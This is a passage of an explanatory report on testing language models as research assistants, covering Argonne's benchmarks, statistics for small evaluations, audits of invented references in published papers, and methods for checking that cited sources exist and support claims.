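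Even a model's score on the right kind of question can be a poor guide to how it will do on a whole project. Song and colleagues also ran eight projects in which a model proposed candidates, a program scored them, and the model used the scores to propose better ones. In one project, the models searched for metal compounds with a particular electronic property. They had done badly on questions about such compounds, yet three of them found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals. In the retrosynthesis project, models that had scored well on single questions often produced invalid molecules or reactions when they had to plan a whole route, and they failed to beat older specialized software. GPT-4o, the oldest model in that project, outperformed the other models. For someone who wants complete synthesis routes from a model, a test on complete routes is therefore more informative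 than a test on single questions.

Taking a vote among several models would not have helped much on the hardest questions. Four leading models from different companies tended to do badly on the same scenarios, and all four made the same mistake on 4 of the 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials.

### Two methods from Argonne

The Scientific Discovery Evaluation took dozens of contributors, but a single research group can run a much smaller test. A good example comes from atomic layer deposition (ALD), a way of growing very thin films by exposing a surface to two reactive gases in turn. Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*, tested GPT-4o on ALD at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory. Six specialists wrote 70 questions that a researcher new to a process might ask an assistant,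 such as "What is a good ALD process for MgF2?" Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, without web search. Seven specialists then graded the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, specificity, relevance and accuracy, producing 236 reviews in total.

The average grade was 3.7 for quality and 3.9 for accuracy, but 25 of the 70 answers (36%) got a 1 or 2 for quality from at least one specialist, and the team found at least five suspected hallucinations. Asked about magnesium fluoride, GPT-4o suggested nitrogen trifluoride or sulfur hexafluoride as a source of fluorine, and the specialists found no record of anyone growing the film that way. Both gases appear in papers about atomic layer deposition, one in work on other fluoride films and the other in work on etching, so a newcomer who searched for them would have found what looked like support.

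Accuracy grades were lower on more specific questions (p = 0.007), and quality grades were lower on harder ones (p = 0.033). The team made eight such comparisons, so a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.00625, which neither result meets. Both are still plausible, and results like these help a user decide what to delegate. Multiple-choice questions would have missed much of this. In the American Institute of Physics summary of the work, *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025), Yanguas-Gil said that conventional tests "miss other aspects such as the relevance or usefulness of the response".

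The group later tested whether models could operate a deposition tool, using two types of request (Yanguas-Gil, 2026, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*). In an instruction task, the user named the gases ("Grow ten cycles of TMA/water") and the model had to write the matching command. In a process identification task, the user named only the film ("Grow ten cycles of alumina") and the model had to choose the gases as well. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.0 on instructions but 0.72 on the 30 identification tasks. GPT-5 scored 1.0 and 0.93. Models did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on counterintuitive chemistry, such as using a typical oxidant to grow a pure metal. A laboratory that specializes in unusual films would probably see lower scores.

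*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes Argonne's more general method for evaluating a model as a research assistant. It combines multiple-choice questions, open questions, lab-style experiments and field-style experiments. In a lab-style experiment, researchers work through a problem from their own specialty with the model and judge its help at each stage. They use older, recent and unsolved problems, since comparing the three helps to separate memory from ability. The experiments took two researchers five to six hours. For the field-style part, the team gathered 180 conversations between scientists and models. Such conversations show what people actually ask, but they rarely come with a known right answer, so they complement a graded test rather than replace it.

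### Running a small test

A researcher can start by listing the tasks they plan to delegate, in the form the model will receive them. "Extract the growth temperature and film thickness from a paper's methods section into a table" is specific enough to test and suggests what an error would look like, whereas "Help with the literature" is too vague. If the researcher plans to delegate a whole chain of work, the list should include some complete chains, since the retrosynthesis project showed that success on the parts may not carry over to the whole.

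The test items should then come from unpublished or recent work, to avoid contamination. Laboratory notebooks, failed experiments and analyses you have not yet submitted are good sources. *ResearchBench* (2025) presents an automated version of this idea for hypothesis generation, in which software extracts new items from newer papers as the old ones enter models' training data. Cappello and colleagues plan to keep about 70% of their new questions private for the same reason. If the assistant can search the web, it may find the answers to items drawn from recent papers, and turning off search means testing a different setup from the one you will use. Unpublished material avoids this problem but raises concerns about confidentiality. The Argonne team ran its questions on a private copy of GPT-4o inside the laboratory. Groups without that option should check what their provider does with uploads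 before pasting in unpublished data.

It's best to choose items at random from your past work if you can, because people tend to remember the difficult and interesting cases, and a test made of those will give too high an error rate for routine work. The test should also include a few questions whose correct answer is "the paper doesn't report this". Without them, a model that fills in every cell of a table will look better than it is.

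Whoever runs the test should write the rubric (the grading rules) before anyone sees the model's answers. It should give the correct answer and its source, how far off a number may be, and whether an omission counts as an error. Graders who decide these things afterwards will be tempted to adjust the standard to fit an answer that reads well. A colleague should check the rubric's answers, since specialists who write test questions often get some of the answers wrong.

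Two experts should grade every answer independently, without knowing which model or person wrote it. Including some answers written by colleagues makes the blinding more effective and shows how often people make the same errors. The Argonne specialists graded independently, but they knew that all the answers came from one model.

Report how often the two experts agree, and correct for chance. Suppose they grade 100 answers, both accept 85, both reject 5, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90%, which sounds high. But each expert accepts 90% of answers, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieve:

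(0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

This is only moderate agreement. The model's error rate is 5% if an answer counts as wrong only when both experts reject it, and 15% if one rejection is enough, so a report should give both figures.

A useful test records how serious each error is as well as how many there are. In the Argonne test, GPT-4o sometimes wrote the parts of a chemical formula in the wrong order, and sometimes recommended processes that nobody seems to have used. The specialists considered the formula errors minor, but the grading scale had no separate measure of severity. For a small test, it is enough to separate errors that would change a conclusion, waste an experiment or damage equipment from those that wouldn't.

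Before the test, the tester should fix the model version, the harness and the prompts. The tester should record these with the date, whether search was on, any standing instructions, and the randomness setting if the provider offers one. Each item should go in a new conversation, because earlier questions and answers become part of the model's input and can change later answers. The tester should also run at least some items several times. Yanguas-Gil describes a test in which an agent had to find the shortest gas exposures that still gave full growth, with ten runs for each starting condition. The agent almost always reported success and the growth was close to the maximum, but the exposure times it settled on varied considerably between runs, which a single run would not have shown.

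It helps to repeat the test after each model update and whenever you change the prompt or the harness. Newer versions are usually better, but not on every task. On the 30 process identification tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.85 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.78. The gap is larger than the variation between runs, but it amounts to only about two tasks, so it may not hold for other films.

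When two versions of a model are tested on the same items, only the items that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss. Nine losses and one gain after an update would be good evidence that the new version is worse (p = 0.02), but eight losses and two gains would not be (p = 0.11).

### How many items to check

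A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of getting n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Thirty checks that find no errors are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, and lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 such checks.

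If a test finds any errors, the range also has a lower end. With 3 errors in 100, the upper end is 8.5%, the error rate at which 3 or fewer errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is 0.6%, the rate at which 3 or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time.

| Result | Compatible error rates (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 errors in 30 | up to about 10% |
| 0 errors in 100 | up to about 3% |
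| 0 errors in 300 | up to about 1% |
| 3 errors in 30 | 2.1% to 26.5% |
| 3 errors in 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 5 errors in 10 | 19% to 81% |

The same arithmetic applies to published scores. In the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, the model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered all 20 questions on whether molecules meet a common rule of thumb for oral drugs, but an error rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. Some other scenarios had only five to ten questions.

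The same rule applies to serious errors counted separately. If 100 answers contain three minor errors and no serious ones, the serious error rate is probably below 3%. This test is too small for a task in which one serious error in a hundred would be too many, so the user will have to check every output or run a longer test.

These figures assume that the items are a random sample of the work and that errors are independent. If 300 references come from ten prompts, one misinterpreted prompt can make thirty references wrong, so the number of prompts is a safer value for n.

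### Objections to small tests

The most common objection is that testing takes too much time. If each of the 236 reviews at Argonne took five minutes, the grading alone took about 20 hours, and someone still had to supply the questions. A 30-item test with two graders, each spending ten minutes per answer, takes ten hours. This is a lot for a group that only wants help with routine code, which it can check as it goes. It is more reasonable for a group that plans to run one prompt over thousands of records. Most of the work of writing items and rubrics is also done only once, since the same private set can be reused for several model updates. In a larger example of reuse, the research institute Ai2 reran its existing benchmark of more than 2,400 research problems on newer models, including GPT-5.5 (*AstaBench update*, 2026).

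Much of the testing for a model that will control equipment can be done without the equipment. Yanguas-Gil recommends starting with open questions that experts grade, then using larger sets of questions that software can score, and then comparing the model's commands with the correct ones before connecting it to anything. The last stage uses a simulated instrument. Testing this way catches many errors before they can waste materials or contaminate a chamber.

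Small samples are a more serious problem, but they are much better for ruling a model out than for approving it. Five errors in ten items exclude an error rate below about 19%, which is enough to stop the test for most purposes. No errors in 30 items is much less informative, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time would get that result about a fifth of the time. A sensible plan is to start with ten or twenty items, drop any model that does badly, and spend the remaining effort on the rest.

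Disagreement among experts is harder to fix. Average quality grades at Argonne ranged from 3.2 for the strictest specialist to 4.1 for the most generous, although they reviewed different subsets of the answers. Answers across the test received more than three reviews on average, and at least 16 of the 25 poorly graded answers got exactly one low grade, so specialists probably often disagreed about the same answer. Cappello and colleagues report that only 61% of reviewers agreed on accepting questions, before any model had answered them. A clearer rubric and a discussion after independent grading will settle some disagreements. Items on which the field itself is divided are better reported separately, since a single accuracy figure would only reflect which expert did the grading.

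The last objection is that a test of a closed model may soon be out of date. A closed model is one that users can reach only by sending text to the provider's service and getting text back. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, explain why this makes results hard to reproduce. Providers update models under the same name, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old versions. They can also change hidden parts of the product, such as standing instructions, filters and search. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison in full.

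Recording the model's version and the test date helps later readers know when not to expect the same behaviour, but it does not stop the model from changing. Rerunning a few fixed items every week or so can catch an unannounced change. A stronger solution is to use an open-weights model and keep a copy of its files, along with the code and details of the hardware and software, which can also affect the output. This may mean accepting a somewhat weaker model. In the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, the open-weights DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.600, compared with 0.658 for GPT-5.

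How much this matters depends on what the researcher claims. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models sufficient for generating candidate solutions that someone can verify. If a chemist makes a compound by a route that a model suggested, and measurements confirm the product, the result remains valid even after the provider retires the model. But if a paper used a model to classify 10,000 records and checked only 300 of them, its conclusions depend on the error rate of the version it used. If that version is gone, other researchers can recheck the records but can't rerun the classification.

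## Checking that cited works exist

Checking that a cited work exists usually takes only a minute or two, but even researchers who know the risk miss invented references. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that he once used a chatbot to polish a journal commentary. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked his own over several rounds of revision, but the editor questioned one that the chatbot had added and that did not exist. Topaz has since led two of the largest audits of invented references in published papers.

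### How invented references get into papers

A model that generates a reference without looking it up is most likely to get it wrong when its training data rarely mentions the work. ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어* describes GhostCite, a study from Nankai and Tsinghua universities in which 13 models generated 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science. The share of citations to nonexistent works was 14% for DeepSeek, the lowest, 22% for Claude 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Hunyuan, the highest. Among citations dated 2025, 98.75% were to nonexistent works, probably because the training data contained few papers that recent.

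Invented references can also appear when nobody has asked for any. A psychologist whose paper contained false references told Retraction Watch that she kept her real sources in a reference manager, but that each round of redrafting with AI and other tools produced invented ones. She said she deleted some, kept others to verify later in case they were real but hard to find, and then submitted the wrong draft.

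Other fakes come from earlier papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) traced one invented reference to an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari thinks a model learned the reference from that version, although a person could also have copied it. People do copy mistakes from each other's reference lists. GhostCite found the same wrong title for one well-known paper in 16 publications.

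Ansari's study is the most detailed look at the forms that invented references take. It uses data from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI detection software. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers. Between three and five expert reviewers had read each paper. Ansari sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault:

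| Category | Number | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication: everything is invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal | Searching for the title |
| Partial attribute corruption: real and false details are mixed | 27 | Nine people who did publish together in 2020, with the wrong title, volume and pages | Comparing every detail with one record |
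| Identifier hijacking: a working identifier leads to a different paper | 4 | A valid arXiv number attached to an unrelated title and authors | Reading the page that the link opens |
| Placeholder hallucination: the model left a template unfilled | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Reading the reference list |
| Semantic hallucination: the title suits the field but does not exist | 1 | A 2023 article on interpreting GPT-2, apparently credited to a real researcher in that area | Searching for the title |

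The coding scheme gave each reference both a primary and a secondary category, which almost guaranteed the finding Ansari emphasizes, that every reference had more than one fault. Ansari also did all the coding alone, and a total fabrication is hard to distinguish from a semantic hallucination. The more useful result is that identifier hijacking was the secondary fault in another 29 references. About a third of the 100 could therefore pass a check that only involved clicking the link and seeing a real paper.

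Familiar author names are also weak evidence that a reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found that when the author names in an invented reference match real people, those people have published 68.8% more than the authors in comparable real references.

### What the audits counted

Published estimates of the frequency of invented references range from one reference in 24,000 to one paper in 20. Much of this variation is because the audits counted different things.

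Zhao and colleagues took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, searched for their titles in an index built from two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then removed entries that were not academic references, corrected badly extracted titles and tried Google Scholar for the rest. Some references had always failed such searches, because of formatting faults or because the databases did not list the work. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over the earlier level.

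In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references across the four archives, assuming that the trend up to August continued to December. Existing screening stops few of them. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, and 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the published versions.

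This design doesn't require judging any single reference, but it attributes the whole increase to language models. If authors also began citing more reports and web pages that databases don't list, the estimate is too high. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in arXiv subfields where more abstracts show signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that models are a major cause. The method also counts a reference with a real title and false authors as a match, which makes the estimate too low.

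Topaz's team judged references in PubMed Central one by one and found far fewer fabrications than Zhao and colleagues estimated. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) describes the results, which appeared in *The Lancet* in May. The team's software checked 97.1 million references from papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone, about twice the audit's total for the whole period. In the audit, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

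The main reason is probably that the Lancet audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 23% of them. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only with a false identifier or one belonging to another article. Most of the fakes may well have been in the 23%. The audit also defined fakes narrowly. According to dpa-AFX's *Study Finds Sharp Rise In Fake References In Medical Research Papers* (2026), it classed a real reference with wrong details as an error, not a fake.

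Another audit by the team, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, covered 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the audit checked 21.6 million references and classified 1,135 in 619 papers as fabricated. The share of papers affected rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. The audit kept only references with a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that publishers assign to an article, so it probably missed many fakes for the same reason. Many computer science conferences do not assign DOIs, which may also explain why the audit found a higher rate in physics than in computer science, whereas Zhao and colleagues found computer science among the worst fields.

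Two independent experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references in the *PNAS* audit and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. If that share holds for all 1,135, about 161 flags were false alarms, or 3.2 per 10,000 papers. The reported rate for 2023 was 6.3 affected papers per 10,000. If the false alarms were spread evenly over the years, up to half of the 2023 rate could come from false alarms, and the real growth since then would be steeper than reported.

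Audits of computer science conferences have found much higher shares of papers with fake references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences. Software flagged cited titles that were missing from the databases, and the authors checked those by hand. Papers with at least one fake reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The authors stopped checking a paper once they found one fake reference, so the study gives no rate per reference. They also checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's main conferences, so the rate per paper is a lower bound.

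*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited four machine learning and security conferences, counting works that don't exist and real works with substantially wrong author lists, but ignoring errors in the year or venue. Usually fewer than 1% of references had either problem, but about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at the security conference USENIX Security 2025 contained at least two likely fakes. GPTZero found a much lower rate at NeurIPS, where about 1.1% of the papers it scanned contained at least one fake. Part of the gap may be because GPTZero's staff confirmed each case, while *Phantom References* counted likely ones. Different definitions probably don't explain all of it, since GPTZero's list also includes real papers with false authors. GPTZero also found more than 50 invented references in papers submitted to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, including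 some papers that reviewers had given an average of 8 out of 10.

GhostCite audited 56,381 published papers from AI and security conferences, and 16 researchers spent about a month rechecking 2,530 suspect citations by hand. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers contained an invalid citation in each year from 2020 to 2024, so the problem predates ChatGPT. The figure rose to 1.61% in 2025.

The table separates rates per reference from rates per paper. For GhostCite and the two Columbia audits listed, the rate per reference is the number of fake references divided by the number checked.

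| Audit | Papers | Share of references | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% above the old level | Up 2 to 23 percentage points |
| Columbia, *The Lancet* | Medicine, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.004% | 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Columbia, *PNAS* | Physical sciences, engineering and computing, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.005% | 0.23% in early 2026 |
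| Russinovich and colleagues | Machine learning and security conferences | Usually below 1% | About 5% with two or more, at two 2025 conferences |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language processing conferences | Not counted | 2.59% in 2025 |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | Not given | 1.1% |
| GhostCite | AI and security conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 0.03% | 1.61% in 2025 |

Even when a small share of references are fake, a much larger share of papers can contain at least one. If 0.4% of references are fake and they are spread randomly across papers, a paper with 40 references has about a 15% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.996⁴⁰). In practice, some papers contain several, so fewer papers are affected than this calculation suggests. In the *PNAS* audit, 27 papers contained more than a third of all the fakes.

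Press reports add to the confusion by using another unit. The Lancet audit's figure of 56.9 per 10,000 is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, while 1 in 277 means that about 36 in 10,000 papers had at least one fabricated reference.

Nobody knows the true rate of invented references. The Columbia figures undercount them because of the identifier filters, and the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may include some ordinary errors. All the audits that track changes over time show a sharp rise by 2025, despite their different methods. Invented references also appear outside obscure journals. Among biomedical journals, Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in the bottom tenth by impact and the lowest in the top tenth, but no clear trend in between.

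### Whether the problem is passing

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested whether 50 widely cited findings about LLMs still hold for 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder (2023), who asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, although some models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best current models fabricate almost no citations, or none. Queen and Zou published the work online on 2 November 2026, without peer review.

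According to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, Topaz responded that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. His team also has a September preprint that appears to directly contradict the article's headline, in which 26 models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked to supply. But an average over 26 models can include some that almost never invent references and others that nearly always do, as the spread in GhostCite shows. Supplying references on a narrow medical topic may also be harder than writing a short literature review.

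The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Queen and Zou measured how often a model invents a reference in response to certain prompts. The audits measured how many invented references reached print, which depends on three quantities:

published fakes = references taken from models × share invented × share that nobody catches

Suppose authors take 1 million references from models in one year, 20% are invented, and checks miss 5% of those. Then 10,000 fake references are published. If the invented share later falls to 5%, but authors take 5 million references and checks miss 10% of the fakes, the number published rises to 25,000. These figures are made up, but the number of fake references in the literature could grow in this way even if models invent them a quarter as often.

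The audits also lag behind new models because a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, according to Topaz. The latest paper in either the Lancet or the *PNAS* audit appeared in March 2026, so its authors probably submitted it in the second half of 2025. Neither audit could have detected an improvement in models released in the summer of 2026. Papers published in 2027 will be a much better test of whether newer models are reducing the number of fake references in published papers.

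Fake citations already in the literature will continue to make checking harder even if models stop inventing new ones. Google Scholar creates entries for works that papers cite, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that they could not match to any real publication. A researcher who searches for an invented title may therefore find it listed, and so may a model with web search.

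It is less clear how much web search lowers the rate of invented references. The rate in published papers kept rising through 2025, while assistants with search were spreading. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these assistants may have contributed to the rise, which began in mid-2024, by automatically assembling citations from web pages. The rise is only weak evidence about search, since total use of AI was growing too. A good test would give the same prompts to the same model with search on and off, and check every reference.

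Given Queen and Zou's result, researchers who use the newest models will probably have far fewer fakes in their own reference lists than the 2023 studies would suggest. The result is less reassuring for editors and referees, because they cannot tell from a reference list which model helped to write it, or whether the authors copied some of it from an older paper.

### How to check a reference list

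The check should use the final version of the manuscript, since any round of AI editing can add or change references. Authors who use a reference manager can start by comparing the list in the manuscript with their library. Anything in the manuscript that is missing from the library needs an explanation. Each reference should then go through these steps:

1. Resolve the identifier. Look up the DOI, PubMed number or arXiv number and see what it leads to. If it leads nowhere, it may be a typing error, so go on to step 3. Many real books, older articles and conference papers have no identifier at all.
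2. Match the title and authors with the page that the identifier opens. The year, journal and page numbers should agree with the same record. This step exposes identifier hijacking and most mixtures of real and false details.
3. Search a second index for the exact title if the identifier is missing, dead or wrong. Google Scholar, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover different works. A bare entry with no abstract, publisher's page or full text behind it does not count as a match, because it may exist only because other papers cite it.
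4. Look by hand. Open the journal's table of contents for that volume, the conference proceedings, a library catalogue or the author's own list of publications.

The last step is slow, but it can settle a case that databases leave open. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes a paper that cited a 2020 conference paper on pages 36 to 42. No paper in those proceedings begins on page 36, and the title does not exist in the literature. Another reference in the audited paper had a real title but the wrong year, and the work was by three other people.

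If all four steps fail, whoever added the reference should be able to produce a copy of the work. If nobody can, the reference must be removed, and the claim it supported needs another source. Asking the chatbot to correct the reference is risky because the replacement may also be invented, so it has to go through the same steps.

A mismatch does not prove that a model was involved. Denny and colleagues closely checked 828 references whose authors seemed to disagree with the publisher's records, and found real errors in the author lists of 225. The most common error by far was a missing author. For example, one reference to a brain-imaging study of writing prose and code left out two of the study's six authors. Authors should correct these errors, but such errors are weak evidence that a reference was invented. Denny and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if it contained verifiably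 false information and repeated searches found no matching publication. By this strict standard, they found invented references in 2.3% of the papers at their field's main symposium in 2026.

It is tempting to check a sample of the references and trust the rest. But most affected papers contain only one or two fakes (49 of the 53 that GPTZero found at NeurIPS), and a sample will usually miss them. Suppose that a paper has 60 references, two of them fake, and an editor picks 10 at random to check. The first fake is outside the sample with probability 50/60. If it is, the second is also outside with probability 49/59. The chance of missing both is

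(50/60) × (49/59) = 0.69

If two of the 60 references on a list are fake, an editor who checks 10 at random will find neither 69% of the time. Checking 30 still misses both 25% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the editor would have to check 47, and at that point it makes sense to check the other 13. Checking all 60 takes two hours at two minutes each, and software can do most of the early steps.

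None of this shows whether a real work supports the claim attached to it, which is a separate and harder check.

### Checking software and its false alarms

Reference-checking programs extract each reference from a manuscript, look it up in several databases and flag whatever they can't match. Russinovich and colleagues released one called RefChecker as open-source software. If a database search fails, RefChecker tries a web search before it flags the reference. One large scan with it cost about $0.04 per paper. GPTZero sells a similar tool.

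The difficulty is that real references vastly outnumber fakes, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false flags than true ones. Take 10,000 references of which 0.4% are fake, which is close to the arXiv rate that Zhao and colleagues found. Suppose that a checker has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of real references. Then:

- There are 40 fakes, and the checker flags 38 of them.
- There are 9,960 real references, and it flags about 100 of them.
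- Of the roughly 138 flags, 38 are right, so its precision is about 28%.

Nearly three in four flagged references are genuine, so a flag does not prove fabrication. The software is still very useful because it reduces the number of references a person has to check from 10,000 to 138, and it misses only two fakes among the 9,862 it passes.

The checker's precision depends on where the references come from. If an old model invents 20% of its references, a raw list of 10,000 contains 2,000 fakes. The checker flags 1,900 of these and 80 real references, so its precision is 96%. A flag in such a list is therefore much stronger evidence that a reference is fake than a flag in a typical manuscript.

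A citation that fails an automatic check is not necessarily fake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) automatically checked 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI and could not verify 939 of them, or 17%. Of these failures, 78.5% came from text that the software had read or split incorrectly. Another 16.4% had a DOI that led nowhere, and only 5.1%, or about 48 citations, resembled nothing in the databases. The number of fakes could be higher than 48, since some of the dead DOIs may also have been invented.

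The publisher's data can also be wrong. In 229 of the 828 cases Denny and colleagues examined, the reference in the published PDF was correct but the publisher's database had an error, such as a missing "et al." Another 188 were acceptable variants of the publisher's record. Anyone investigating a flag should therefore start with the reference as it appears in the paper, not with the text the software extracted.

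Large audits need an extremely low rate of false alarms. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the Lancet audit, because even a tiny rate produces many wrong flags across so many references. His team added several layers of checks, including a language model and independent human reviewers, and reports a final accuracy of 91%. That figure can't apply to all 97.1 million references, since 9% would be 8.7 million mistakes, and the audit flagged only 4,046. It probably describes a smaller sample that people reviewed. By the same arithmetic as before, the *PNAS* audit wrongly flagged only about 7 references per million. Filters that strict almost certainly miss some fakes, which is another reason the Columbia figures are low.

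Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence than a single flag. Sakai and colleagues' software produced candidates in 2,950 papers, and only 10% of those papers turned out to contain a fake. The share rose steeply with the number of candidates:

| Candidates in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
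| 9 or more | 10 | 100% |

Sakai and colleagues suggest further checks on any paper with three or four candidates. This is a sensible way for a conference with thousands of papers to decide where to start, but checking only those papers would miss about two-thirds of the affected ones, which had only one or two candidates. An author with a single manuscript has just a few flags and can check them all before submitting.

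## Checking that a source supports the claim

An AI agent answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines reported that efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, and cited PubMed record 34407296. The record exists, but it is for an eye study that does not mention vaccines. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports this example from an audit of several thousand citations. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text but attached the wrong identifier.

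This reference would pass an existence check. Given the identifier, a reference manager would fill in the correct title, author list and page range for the eye study. But a reader could not learn from that study who took part in the vaccine trial or how long the follow-up lasted. Other wrong-paper citations are harder to spot because the cited work is on the right subject but found a smaller effect, studied a different group or reached the opposite conclusion.

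### Why search tools leave this error in place

An assistant with search can take real references from a database and still attach the wrong paper to a sentence, or write a sentence that claims more than the paper does. Looking up the paper's record will not reveal either error.

Jeong tested three open-weights models on unsettled biomedical questions. Each model could call ten search tools covering PubMed, trial registries and databases of genes and drugs. Of the 4,863 citations the models produced, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that don't exist. An LLM judge, GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract of each real record and graded whether it supported the claim. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, repeated the grading.

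| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Jeong's headline figure is that 15.9% of citations gave no support. But the first judge rated only 37.4% as fully supportive, so the result depends heavily on how one counts partial support. The paper's text puts the partial share at 28.1% in one place, but the rows for the three models combine to 46.7%. The GLM-5.1 row covers only 97 citations. GLM-5.1 was also the first judge, though it gave its own citations the worst grades.

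In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saqlain (2026) gave two small Gemini models 100 biomedical claims written by experts and asked whether the literature supported them. Without search, the models cited 335 PubMed identifiers. Of these, 327 existed, but only 3 led to a paper relevant to the claim. One model supported a claim about the regulation of inflammatory molecules with an article called "The proper eyeglasses for children". PubMed identifiers are serial numbers, and almost any number in the range already issued belongs to some article, so the existence of an identifier is very weak evidence that the cited paper is relevant.

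When the models could search PubMed, 67% of the 399 papers they cited were relevant, a large improvement. But a paper counted as relevant if it studied the things named in the claim and the relationship between them, even if it contradicted the claim. The 67% may also be too low, because the LLM judge accepted only 21 of 25 papers already known to be relevant. If it rejected relevant papers at the same rate throughout, the true share would be about 80%.

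Many of the remaining errors occurred because the agents didn't find the right paper. They typically stopped after one or two of their four permitted searches, and they found the experts' paper for only about a fifth of the claims that had one. Each model judged 62% of the claims correctly using its own searches, compared with 86% and 79% when Saqlain gave them the experts' papers. This was a pilot with small models, and larger ones may search better.

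### Where research agents lose the source

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which run dozens of searches and write a long report with citations. Software extracted each citation with its claim, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. LLM judges then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

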